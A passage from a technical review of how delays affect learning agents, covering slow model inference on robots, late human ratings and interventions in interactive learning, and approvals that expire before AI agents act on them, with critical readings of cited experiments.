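| Network | 6.9 | 21.2 |
| Resizing images | 1.4 | 11.2 |
| Other | 3.0 | 9.7 |
| Total | 108.8 | 139.0 |

Running the model accounted for 90% of the delay on the fixed robot and 70% on the mobile one. The total delays varied far less than the WiFi delays, with standard deviations of 2 and 7 milliseconds.

### Computing time as an action delay

Suppose a robot needs a new action every 50 milliseconds, but its model takes 200 milliseconds to compute one. Each action then takes effect four steps after the camera image it was based on, when an object moving at 10 centimetres per second is 2 centimetres from where the image showed it. A smaller model that takes 50 milliseconds would act one step late, when the object has moved only 5 millimetres. The larger model may choose better actions for the scene in the image, but it does better overall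 only if this outweighs the effect of the extra delay.

The slow model also produces only one action every four steps. At the other three steps, the robot needs a default, such as holding still or repeating its last command. An engineer could run four copies of the model, started one step apart, to get an action at every step, but each action would still be four steps late.

Even with several copies running, slow computing leaves a gap in the list of pending actions. The copy that starts at step 10 doesn't have the actions for steps 11, 12 and 13, because the copies that started at steps 7, 8 and 9 are still computing them.

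### Running copies of a slow model in turn

Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, using a scheduler to keep the copies evenly spaced. Because of the gap, they leave pending actions out of the model's input.

They divide the regret into three parts: the cost of learning, the cost of steps without a chosen action, and the cost of acting late. Enough copies remove the second part but not the third. In the worst case, the loss per action from acting n steps late is at least of order

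1 − pⁿ,

where p is the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation. If p = 0.99, this is 0.04 for four steps and 0.998 for 599 steps. If the world is deterministic, p is 1 and the bound is zero at any delay.

The figure of 599 steps comes from experiments by Riemer and colleagues, who used Game Boy and Atari games that kept running at about 60 frames per second while the agent computed. A network with a billion parameters took about ten seconds to choose an action, so on Atari it acted 599 frames late. To act at every frame, it would need about 599 copies, and the researchers gave each copy its own processor core.

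In Tetris, a single copy of a network with a million or more parameters did no better than random play, while staggered copies scored much higher, even with a billion parameters. The Atari results depended on how predictable the game was. Agents surpassed human scores in Krull despite long delays, but delay made human-level play very hard to maintain in Boxing, where the opponent moves unpredictably.

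In the Tetris and Atari tests, however, Riemer and colleagues trained a small network with the delays they had measured for larger ones. This isolates the effect of delay, but it can't show whether a larger network's better choices would make up for its delay. They did train the full 100-million-parameter network on battles in Pokémon Blue, where staggered copies made faster progress than a single copy that acted once every 70 frames. Progress per action was about the same, so the gain came from acting more often.

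### Giving new observations a shorter path

Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, change the network instead of copying it. If each layer takes one step to compute, a three-layer network acts three steps late. The layers can work in parallel on different observations, so the network still produces an action at every step. Extra connections let newer observations skip some of the layers. Each action then depends on a three-step-old observation processed by all three layers, a two-step-old one processed by two, and a one-step-old one processed by one.

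The network also receives recent actions as input. The newest input is only one layer's computing time old, so the network can use actions that were unknown when it began processing the older observations.

Anokin and colleagues tested this in simulators, with a fixed computing time per layer and three runs per task. On Hopper, the agent matched an undelayed SAC agent even when each layer took four steps. On HalfCheetah, it fell well short of the undelayed agent when each layer took one step. To find out why, they trained it to copy an undelayed agent whose return was 11,000. Its return was 7,590, about the same as the 7,892 it reached when it learned on its own. This suggests that the limit was what the network could compute along its short paths, rather than the learning algorithm. On Ant, the extra connections raised the return from 3,595 to 5,719 even without delay, so part of the benefit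 there may be unrelated to delay.

Parallel computation made a graphics processor up to 350% faster on a network of 100 layers. The agents' networks in the experiments had at most five layers, however, so the largest speed gains are for networks much deeper than those that learned the tasks.

### Robots that plan in chunks

Models such as π0.5 produce a sequence of commands, called an action chunk, in each call. In the experiments of Black and colleagues, a chunk had 50 commands at 20-millisecond intervals, enough for one second of movement. A single copy of the model can therefore keep the robot supplied with commands if it starts computing the next chunk before the current one runs out.

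Joining the chunks is difficult. The old chunk might take the arm over an obstacle and the new one under it. Switching between them halfway causes a jerk, and averaging them may send the arm towards the obstacle. The simplest alternative is to stop and wait for each new chunk, which slows the robot down and makes it move differently from the demonstrations it learned from.

Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, makes each new chunk consistent with the commands the robot will carry out while the chunk is being computed. Suppose the robot has carried out 25 commands from a chunk and the next computation will take six steps. The next six commands will run before the new chunk is ready, so the method fixes them at the start of that chunk. It guides the following 19 towards the old plan, with decreasing strength, and leaves the last 25 unconstrained. This resembles filling in the missing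 part of a picture so that it fits the rest. The six fixed commands are pending actions, but the method imposes them on the model's output instead of adding them to its input. It therefore works with a model that was never trained for delay, although each call takes 97 milliseconds instead of 76.

Black and colleagues compared the methods on six real tasks, including folding shirts, plugging in network cables and lighting a candle with a match. They ran 480 episodes, ten for each combination of task, method and delay, and added artificial delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds in some of them. Real-time chunking completed work at the same rate with the added delay as without it, while the robot that stopped to wait worked steadily more slowly as the delay grew. Averaging worked at the normal delay, but with 100 milliseconds more, the arms shook so much that they triggered the robot's protective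 stop.

Real-time chunking clearly outperformed waiting only when there was extra delay. Results on individual tasks are also uncertain, because a method that succeeds half the time can easily succeed three or seven times in ten trials. The result also does not show that 200 milliseconds of extra delay is harmless in general, because shirts and cables mostly stay where they are while the robot computes.

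Several later methods prepare the model in other ways for commands that are already fixed. One simulates delays during training so that the model learns to continue from those commands. VLASH gives the model the position the robot will have reached when the new chunk starts, and *FutureRTC* (2026) also predicts the camera's observation at that time. In *FlashVLA* (2026), a method that produces actions in a continuous stream succeeded in 90.6% of trials on 50 simulated tasks with a one-step delay, compared with 86.9% for VLASH at the same delay and 86.0% for π0.5 when the robot stopped to wait for its output.

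### When the target keeps moving

*VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how computing time affects task success when objects move. Most results come from a simulator, with 200 trials per success rate, though the team also ran checks on real robots. With a target moving at 10 centimetres per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut π0.5's success at setting a bowl on a plate from 71.5% to 40.5%. Success at grasping a moving bowl fell only from 86.5% to 74.0%. With almost stationary targets, even 200 milliseconds made little difference.

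A robot that stops to compute has two separate problems. It falls behind a moving target, and its information is old when it acts again. Setting down a bowl needs fresh information because the bowl has to land within a zone 3 centimetres wide. Dropping an object into a moving basket with an opening of about 12 centimetres depends more on keeping up with the basket.

Moving while computing solves the first problem. The robot kept following its old chunk of commands while it computed a new one, then skipped the commands in the new chunk whose time had already passed. At a delay of 200 milliseconds, this raised π0.5's success at the basket task from 48.5% to 81.5%, although the information was just as old on average. Another model, GR00T N1.7, improved only from 30% to 32%.

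Calling the model as often as possible can make the information fresher, mainly when the model is fast. Suppose the robot executes a command every 50 milliseconds and normally uses five commands from each chunk. If the model takes 50 milliseconds, constant calling reduces the average age of the information behind each command from 150 to 50 milliseconds. If the model takes 200 milliseconds, the average age falls only from 300 to 275 milliseconds, because the information behind each new chunk is already 200 milliseconds old when the chunk arrives.

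A computer's location can matter more than its power. Wen and colleagues measured computing times on several processors, added assumed network delays, and tested the best schedule for each system on the bowl task. π0.5 succeeded in 95% of trials with a nearby graphics card and a total delay of 38 milliseconds, but in only 41.5% with a data-centre card behind a slow connection and a total delay of 218 milliseconds.

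*RAVEL* (2026) tests a method for shortening robots' response time in tasks with real moving objects, including table-tennis balls and items on a conveyor belt. It reports faster responses and smoother motion on the robots, and higher success rates in simulation.

### Larger models with a separate fast part

Another approach splits the model into a large part that interprets the scene and a small part that chooses the commands. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) describes one such system, in which the large part took about 319 milliseconds on average and the small part about 5.

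In *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the choice of model size. In DASH, the small part uses the newest camera image and the large part's most recent interpretation, which is based on an earlier image. The small part produces new commands in 50 milliseconds, regardless of the large part's size. The undivided model waits for both parts to finish before it sends new commands. The table gives success rates over 250 simulated episodes.

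| Parameters in the large part | Delay, undivided | Success, undivided | Success, split only | Success, split and trained on old inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 103 ms | 64.5% | 61.8% | 65.5% |
| 2 billion | 132 ms | 66.4% | 65.5% | 69.1% |
| 4 billion | 183 ms | 63.6% | 62.3% | 69.5% |
| 8 billion | 243 ms | 62.7% | 62.7% | 65.9% |

Splitting the model raised success only when the small part was also trained on interpretations as old as those it would receive in use. Each success rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the gap at any one size could be chance, though DASH was ahead at all four sizes. The 8-billion-parameter version did no better than the smaller ones even when its commands took only 50 milliseconds, so slow commands were not the only thing limiting it, though its interpretations were also the oldest.

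On a real humanoid robot, DASH picked up and placed objects successfully in 23 of 24 trials, compared with 16 of 24 for the undivided model. If the two systems were equally good, a gap this large would occur only about 2% of the time. But DASH also lined up commands from overlapping chunks using each chunk's measured arrival time, while the other system assumed a fixed interval, which made the robot jerk and sometimes move too fast. Wang and colleagues, who built DASH, attribute the gap to this difference. The trials therefore don't isolate the effect of the faster commands. A third set of trials, with DASH using the fixed interval, would have separated the two effects.

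## Experiments with people whose feedback arrives late

People who train an agent by rating its behaviour also cause a delay, because they have to notice what the agent did, judge it and press a button. By then, a robot that acts four times a second has usually taken one to three more actions. This is a reward delay, but the rating has no label showing which action it refers to, so the learning system has to work that out.

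### Sharing a rating among recent steps

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The agent learns to predict the rating a trainer would give each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. The agent doesn't add up future ratings, because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects.

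If several seconds pass between steps, a person can rate each step before the next one begins. If there are several steps per second, TAMER divides each rating among the recent steps, using an assumed probability density f(x) for a delay of x seconds. Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, give the rule. A step's share is the probability that the delay reaches back to that step. If the step ran from b seconds to a seconds before the button press, its share is

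∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx.

Suppose every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely, each step lasts 0.25 seconds, and the person presses the button at the end of a step. Each step's share is then its overlap with the window from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the press, divided by the window's length of 0.6 seconds.

| Step | Seconds before the press | Overlap with window (s) | Share of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
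| Newest | 0 to 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Second newest | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Third newest | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Fourth newest | 0.75 to 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

If the press comes 0.1 seconds into a step instead, that step gets no credit, and the three before it get 0.25, 0.42 and 0.33. When a person presses several times, TAMER adds up the credit each step receives, so two ratings of +1, one step apart, can give the same step a total of 0.83.

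This rule always gives some credit to steps the person didn't mean to rate. If a robot driving forward turns left by mistake for one step and the person gives a rating of −1, the rule puts at most 0.42 of the blame on the turn and the rest on driving forward. The robot can recover from this only if driving forward earns praise at other times.

The right distribution also depends on the task. Knox and Stone drew on research by William Hockley, who timed people as they searched for an item in a display or in their memory. When there were more items to search, the whole distribution of response times shifted later in the visual task, while in the memory task mainly the tail of slow responses grew longer. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), a study of voice feedback, used a gamma distribution, which falls off gradually for older steps, whereas a uniform distribution has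 no tail.

The agent may need only an approximate distribution of the delays. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) found that ratings with random delays could harm learning if the agent treated them as immediate. Its own method worked even when the real delays followed a different distribution from the one it assumed. Experimenters can also reduce the delay by measuring a faster response. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reports that electrodes on the scalp can detect a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after a person sees an error, and a positive peak after 200 to 500 milliseconds. These signals come sooner than most button presses but are much noisier.

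### A fixed delay with a fading memory

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, took a different approach with COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). COACH assumes a fixed delay of d steps and changes the policy directly, without learning to predict ratings. At each step it computes

e ← λe + ∇ log π(a_{t−d} | s_{t−d}),

θ ← θ + α f e,

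where θ stands for the policy's parameters, f is the rating and α is the learning rate. The gradient, ∇ log π, is the change in parameters that makes the action from d steps ago more likely. The running total e is called an eligibility trace. It lets a rating also affect actions from before that step, with a weight that shrinks by a factor of λ for each step further back.

In a test on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, d was six steps, or 0.198 seconds. This is at the short end of the usual range of reaction times. A short d is safer because the trace still includes the action a person meant if they take longer than d steps to react, but leaves it out if they react faster.

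For ratings of +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, which put about 60% of the trace's weight on actions between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds old and the rest on older ones. For a special rating of +4, λ was 0.9999, so an action from two minutes earlier still had about 70% of the weight of the most recent credited action. The trainer could use this rating to reward a long sequence of behaviour.

One of the paper's co-authors trained the robot in five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. With delays spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, TAMER learned three of them but failed on the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts. It also tended to forget. In one case, many rapid presses had taught the robot to stay still near the ball. A single press for staying still then lowered the predicted rating, and the robot drove off. This failure comes from how TAMER interprets the size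 of a rating, so the comparison doesn't show which method handles delay better.

### Ratings that depend on earlier behaviour

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. Earlier studies offered some indirect evidence for this, because people rated often at first and rarely later, but they might have become tired. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a less tiring way to give feedback. They recorded the faces of 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum as the visitors used key presses to train an agent to play a Mario game. A simulation showed that an agent could learn from ratings predicted from facial expressions alone.

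MacGlashan and colleagues tested more directly whether people's standards change. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. In its first two runs, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third run, every group saw the same acceptable behaviour. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average rating for the first step of that run was 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after acceptable behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. The researchers had also told participants how good their dog was, which may have influenced the ratings.

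COACH therefore treats a rating as the action's advantage, meaning its value minus the value the agent can expect from its current policy. This fits the experiment only roughly. An acceptable dog that repeats its behaviour has zero advantage and a good dog that gets worse has a negative advantage, so the acceptable dog should be rated higher. People gave it the lower average rating, although the difference was not statistically significant.

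If ratings do work this way, a late rating may be based on a policy the agent no longer follows. Suppose three actions in some state are worth 0, 5 and 10. The agent almost always takes the worst one, then tries the middle one, and the trainer gives it +5 for the improvement. Before the rating arrives, the agent learns to take the best action almost every time. The middle action now has an advantage of −5, but the late +5 makes the agent more likely to take that action.

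COACH uses the current policy to compute the direction of the update, but the rating still reflects the old one. If the system had estimates of both policies' worth, it could correct the rating to 5 + 0 − 10 = −5, but COACH keeps none. Lancewicki and colleagues' correction for late losses wouldn't solve this either, because it adjusts for how often each policy takes an action, not for a change in what the rating means. The problem is probably small in the TurtleBot test, because the policy has little time to change during the 0.2-second delay.

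### When the updates lead to a good policy

MacGlashan and colleagues showed that COACH reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the trainer's ratings equal the advantage under the current policy. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) asked what happens under three types of rating: the immediate reward for an action, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matches the policy the trainer wants, and the action's advantage.

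With immediate rewards, COACH can settle on the wrong policy because it ignores the discount factor γ. In one example, going left earns about 4 now and 10 at the next step, while going right earns 10 now. Right is better if γ is below 0.6, but COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and goes left. Shah and colleagues argue that ratings of 1 and 0 cause the same problem. This is less clear, because in a task that never ends, the policy the trainer wants earns a 1 at every step, so it is best at any discount factor.

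Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the step number within the episode, and doesn't let the trace fade. They prove that it converges for all three types of rating, although possibly only to a local optimum. In a 10 × 10 grid with simulated ratings, E-COACH did well with all three types. TAMER did poorly with immediate rewards, because it is designed for ratings that already take the future into account.

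The proofs assume that ratings arrive immediately. But E-COACH credits each rating to every earlier action in the episode, so a rating that is k steps late still reaches the action that earned it. It also reaches the k actions taken since then. These had no influence on the rating, so their effect averages out to zero if the policy stays the same. A constant delay then adds noise and shrinks the updates by a factor of γᵏ without changing their average direction, except through ratings that arrive after the episode ends. This argument fails if the policy changes substantially before the ratings arrive.

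### People who take control late

In several studies from 2025 and 2026, people took control of a robot instead of rating it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each supervised a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes into matching holes 64 times. They could grab the arm and move it at any time. Half of them supervised a competent robot, which would succeed in 75% of trials without help, and the other half supervised an incompetent one, which would succeed in 25%.

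People corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one, according to the researchers, who had expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it later. When the robot's movements made its goal clear, people first corrected the competent robot after 13.6 seconds on average and the incompetent one after 14.8. They also missed 2.8% of the necessary corrections with the competent robot and 11.3% with the incompetent one.

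The figures for missed corrections don't agree with another result in the paper. The incompetent robot was heading for failure in 48 of 64 trials. If a person missed 11.3% of these, about 5 of the roughly 21 trials they left uncorrected, or about a quarter, would be failures, but the paper reports 4.1%. The same calculation gives 1% for the competent robot, where the paper reports 7.1%. The numbers would roughly agree if the analysis had swapped the two groups, and undoing the swap would reverse the finding about missed corrections. It is unclear whether the timing result has the same problem.

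Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, trained a network to predict whether and when a person will correct a robot, using 3,585 corrections by 120 people on the same kind of task. The network predicted better from seven measures of the robot's motion than from the efficiency of its path alone. They conclude that people respond to the history of a movement as well as to the robot's current state, but both versions of the network received a history, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of history.

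For corrections in the first 90% of the movement, combining their timing with the starting point and direction of the push gave a better estimate of which hole the person was aiming for than either alone. But many people waited until the movement was nearly over, and when the analysis included these late corrections, adding the timing made the estimate worse. Neither study of the robot arm separates the time a person needs to react from the time they choose to wait.

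*MILE* (2025) also models when and how people intervene. Ten people used it to train a real robot, and most rated its effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate.

### Asking people how late they were

When a supervisor intervenes late, a robot can learn the wrong lesson. If the supervisor takes over just before the robot hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but not to avoid leaving the path. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studied this problem in simulated driving. Supervisors sometimes reacted too slowly, and sometimes waited to see whether the agent would recover. After each intervention, they rated the severity of the situation, rather than the delay in seconds, on a scale from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (a crash that had already happened or that they couldn't prevent).

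The method assumes that a person steps in when recent errors add up to more than they will tolerate. Suppose a supervisor with a tolerance of 3 took over during one stretch of driving, and a supervisor with a tolerance of 2 let another stretch continue. The errors added up to more than 3 in the first stretch and at most 2 in the second, so the first must be worse. From many such pairs, the system learns a score for how bad each action is in each state. It then trains the agent to copy the supervisor and avoid actions that score as bad.

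On a simulated highway, this agent crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger, which only copies the supervisor. Without extra unsupervised runs, the rate was 50%. When the system used the tolerance the experimenters had asked for instead of the supervisors' own labels, the rate was 58%. The gains were smaller at a roundabout (24% compared with 36%) and at an intersection (40% compared with 45%).

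Zhu and colleagues also varied the delay directly, using a simulated expert and a simulated humanoid robot. With the same amount of data, HG-DAgger's return was 4,165 when the expert intervened early and 3,343 when it intervened late. The new method reached 3,863 with late interventions, recovering about 60% of the difference.

### Ratings and answers that take longer

None of these experiments tests live ratings that arrive minutes or hours late. TAMER's way of sharing credit would be of little use with such delays. If a rating could arrive anywhere up to ten minutes late, TAMER would spread it over 2,400 steps of 0.25 seconds, giving each step about 0.0004 of the credit. The policy could also change completely in that time, since the TurtleBot learned whole behaviours in under two minutes.

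Recording the behaviour solves the problem of matching ratings to actions. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated recorded segments, so each rating was tied to a known segment however long the person took. People often gave different ratings to segments with similar simulator rewards, which suggests that they cared about things the simulator's reward didn't measure.

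The experiments with TAMER, COACH and late interventions also don't test answers to explicit questions. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) comes closer. It compares good-or-bad ratings that the system asks for with ratings that people volunteer, measuring how informative they are and how much effort they take, but it doesn't test what happens when they arrive late. If a robot asks whether to take the left corridor, the answer is clearly about that action, but someone may have blocked the corridor by the time the answer arrives.

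## When a late answer or approval no longer fits the situation

A robot that asks which corridor to take can store the answer as a lesson about the state it was in when it asked, or follow it as an instruction for what to do now. However late the answer arrives, the lesson remains true, but the instruction may be wrong because the robot may no longer be in that state.

### The same answer as a lesson and as an instruction

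In the two-state guessing game, the agent has to name the state the world is in. Suppose the world switches with probability 0.9 at each step, and the agent asks a supervisor for help. The supervisor sees that the world is in state A and answers "name A", but the answer arrives one step late, when the world has probably switched to B. If the agent obeys, it is right only 10% of the time. If it knows the switching probability and the delay, it can name B instead and be right 90% of the time. The supervisor could also give a conditional answer, "name whichever state the world is in". An agent that can observe the current state when this answer arrives is right every time.

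The conditional answer does better only because the agent has a fresh observation. Without one, the agent still has to predict the state and is right at most 90% of the time. Conditional answers also cover only the changes the supervisor thought of. For example, "Take the left corridor unless it is blocked" doesn't help if the floor is wet.

An answer's age alone doesn't determine whether the agent should follow it. In this game, the literal answer is right 10% of the time after one step, 82% after two and 24% after three, because the world tends to switch back.

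Whatever the agent does now, it can still learn from the answer to name A in state A. To do this, it has to store the answer with the state in which it asked. If it stores the answer with the state it is in when the answer arrives, it will usually learn to name A in state B, and that mistake can affect its decisions long afterwards. Late ratings cause a similar problem, but in this example the agent can avoid it by labelling each question.

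### How often approvals expire

An approval is an answer about one proposed action, and a system uses it as an instruction. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how often approvals go out of date before use. In their setup, a controller proposes an action and waits for a language model to approve it while the system under control keeps changing. They count an approval's age from the observation it is based on, so the age includes the time the model takes to decide. At four steps per second, an approval is eight steps old after 2 seconds.

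The experiments used five simulators. DeltaIoT adjusts the links of a wireless sensor network, SimTune tunes a simulator of cloud computing, and mRUBiS repairs an online marketplace. SWITCH chooses between object-detection models, and SimDex assigns jobs to servers. In each, a fixed rule determines whether an action is acceptable. In DeltaIoT, for example, packet loss must be at most 10%.

The researchers recorded runs of each simulator and applied the rule to every proposed action twice, first in the state where the controller proposed it and then in the state recorded some steps later. After eight steps, the verdict had changed in 5.3% of cases in SimDex and 48.4% in DeltaIoT, with the other three simulators in between. In DeltaIoT and SimTune, the rate was near 48% after one step and hardly changed after that. In mRUBiS, it rose from 16.5% at one step to 32.7% at eight. Cutting the delay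 from eight steps to one would therefore reduce the number of changed verdicts in mRUBiS but have almost no effect in DeltaIoT or SimTune.

These figures include actions that were unacceptable at first and became acceptable later. Then, delay makes the system miss an opportunity but doesn't cause a bad action. In a separate set of runs, Shraga and colleagues counted only approvals that were correct when given and wrong eight steps later. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals became wrong in this way. Step lengths differ between the simulators, so these figures don't show which system is riskiest in real time.

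### Estimating a validity horizon

Shraga and colleagues then tested a way to block expired approvals without asking the language model again. Their method, the Freshness-Bounded Shield, estimates a validity horizon for each approval:

horizon = margin / recent volatility.

The margin is the distance between a measured quantity and its limit. The volatility, v, is a running average of how much that quantity z changes per step:

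v_t = 0.1 |z_t − z_{t−1}| + 0.9 v_{t−1}.

Suppose packet loss in DeltaIoT is 0.06 and the limit is 0.10, so the margin is 0.04. If packet loss has recently changed by about 0.005 per step (its volatility), the horizon is 0.04/0.005 = 8 steps. The system carries out the action if the approval is at most eight steps old and otherwise uses a fallback action. If the volatility doubles to 0.01, the horizon falls to four steps. The method also caps the horizon and sets a minimum volatility, so that a short period with little change doesn't make an approval valid forever.

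The table gives the share of approvals that had expired after eight steps, among those that each version let through. The researchers used 30 paired runs for each simulator except SimDex, for which they used 60.

| Simulator | No expiry check | Volatility only | Margin only | Full horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT | 24.0% | 23.9% | 0% | 0% |
| SimTune | 24.7% | 24.0% | 0% | 0% |
| mRUBiS | 13.8% | 8.9% | 0% | 1.8% |
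| SWITCH | 6.8% | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| SimDex | 3.4% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.6% |

The margin alone gave the lowest expiry rates, but a method can also reach 0% by blocking almost every action. In DeltaIoT, blocking too much lowered the reward. The average reward per episode was −960 both without an expiry check and with the full horizon, but −1,050 with the margin alone and −1,200 with a fixed age limit. Using volatility as well as margin therefore avoided needless blocking in DeltaIoT. The paper doesn't report rewards for the other four simulators, where the low expiry rates may have come partly from blocking useful actions.

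The formula would give a guarantee if the volatility were the largest possible change per step. A quantity that moves by at most 0.005 per step can't cross a margin of 0.04 in eight steps. But the method uses an average of recent changes, which can be much smaller than a sudden jump. Suppose packet loss repeatedly stays constant for nine steps and then jumps by 0.05 on the tenth. Just before each jump, the running average has fallen to about 0.003, so an approval with a margin of 0.04 gets a horizon of 13 steps when it has only one step left. The formula can also be too strict. If packet loss alternates between 0.060 and 0.065, it never comes near the limit, but the horizon is only seven or eight steps.

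The experiments have other limits. The replay used recorded states, so it doesn't show how a late action would have affected the system. In the tests of the horizon, the approvals came from the fixed rule, so every one was correct when given. The tests of language models were separate and didn't use the shield. In DeltaIoT, between 11.5% and 36.8% of the approvals from four models were wrong eight steps later, but some may have been wrong from the start. The safety of the fallback also depends on the system, since doing nothing may be safe for a robot arm but dangerous for a drone.

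### Checking the state instead of the age

An age limit on approvals can miss a change that happens soon after the approval. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has permission to pay an invoice, but the company puts the vendor on a blocklist before the agent pays. The approval no longer applies, even though it may be only a minute old.

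The EffectMatch system ties each approval to an expiry time and to the state of the task when it was given. If the state has changed, the approval is void. With a database, EffectMatch locks the relevant tables until it has finished, so their contents can't change after the last check and before it records the payment. It can't lock a remote payment service, so it checks again just before sending the request.

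Each approval also works only once. If the payment service's reply gets lost, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through, and it needs a new approval before it can try again. This prevents the agent from paying twice on an old approval.

On 12 business tasks, EffectMatch completed all 36 correct runs and blocked all 117 runs that would have left a wrong result. Those wrong results came from missing, repeated or altered changes to the data, so the numbers don't measure how well EffectMatch catches expired approvals.

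Tying approvals to the exact state works best for records that rarely change. A robot's joint angles and camera image change at every step, so this rule would void all its approvals. The robot needs a way to distinguish the changes that matter to an approval from those that don't. A validity horizon is one way to try this, but it tracks only one quantity. If that quantity were battery charge, it would miss a blocked corridor.

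*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a related design for approvals that take a long time. The system saves the proposed action with all its settings and lets the agent do other work while a person decides. After the approval, the system resumes exactly where it stopped, so the agent carries out the same action the person saw. But that action can have a different effect by then, perhaps because of the agent's own work during the wait, so the system also needs to check the current state before it resumes.

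Asking for approval again whenever something changes can lead to too many requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that people who have to approve too often get tired of it and grant broad, lasting permissions instead. These permissions can remain in force after the task is over. An expiry time on the agent's credentials doesn't solve this, because the task may end before the credentials expire.

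### Agents that know the date but follow an expired plan

A timestamp helps only if the agent uses it. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with conversations that resume after a long pause. In one, a user books a medical check-up for May 6, and the notes say to fast beforehand and bring certain documents. On June 5, the user returns and asks how to plan the evening. The agent should recognise that the appointment date has passed and that it doesn't know whether the user went.

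The researchers collected 940 responses from five language models to synthetic conversations in Chinese. They kept the conversation the same and changed only the date and how the agent could learn it. In the basic version, the agent could look up the date with a clock tool. Four models did so in 105 of 112 responses after the event date, while the fifth never did.

Of 92 responses from agents that had checked the clock, 42 still treated the past event as upcoming. The agents had usually noticed that the date had passed. In 116 of 346 responses examined across three versions of the test, the model wrote in its reasoning that the date had passed but still told the user to prepare for the event. These four models could also compare dates when asked directly, each answering at least 69 of 70 simple date questions correctly.

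More explicit information reduced the errors. Putting the current date in the user's message cut them from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs of responses. Adding a statement of whether the event date had passed cut them from 73 to 0 in 123 pairs. When the researchers supplied the clock's reading themselves, errors rose from 18 in 93 responses after a 30-day pause to 30 in 93 after a 120-day pause.

A system that stores approvals could likewise calculate whether each one is still valid and give the agent the result. It could also block expired approvals itself, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. But the fact that a date has passed doesn't show what happened on it. When the agents received the explicit statement, 102 of 189 responses contained words suggesting that the event had taken place, although that count includes hedged phrases.

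DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the error in 20 of 24 responses after checking the clock, while its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, made it in none of 21, so language models can avoid this error. Automated judges scored the answers. For 366 of 379 responses, two of the judges agreed on whether the agent treated the event as upcoming.

### Answers that arrive after the work has begun

An answer can lose value even if the outside world stays the same, because the agent has kept working without it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed a piece of information from each task's instructions and supplied it at a chosen point in the agent's work. The missing piece might be the goal, such as which report to write, or an input, such as which data to use.

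The table gives the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. MCP-Atlas tests how agents use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests how they repair code. Each column covers 18 to 28 combinations of task and model.

| When the information arrives | Goal, MCP-Atlas | Input, MCP-Atlas | Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | Input, SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
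| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

On MCP-Atlas, information about the goal helped a lot when it arrived 10% of the way through a task, but no longer helped by 70%. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means the first or second action. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually, and agents that received it at 90% did worse than if they had never received it.

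The paper's abstract states that any answer after the halfway point is worse than none, but on SWE-Bench Pro, late answers still helped at every point tested. Rewriting code may be easier for an agent than undoing a series of tool calls. The samples are also small enough that chance could account for some of the differences.

Gulati and colleagues explain the loss by how much of the agent's work depends on the missing information. If C is the share of the work that the agent has already committed and can't undo, they bound the value of an answer at time t by

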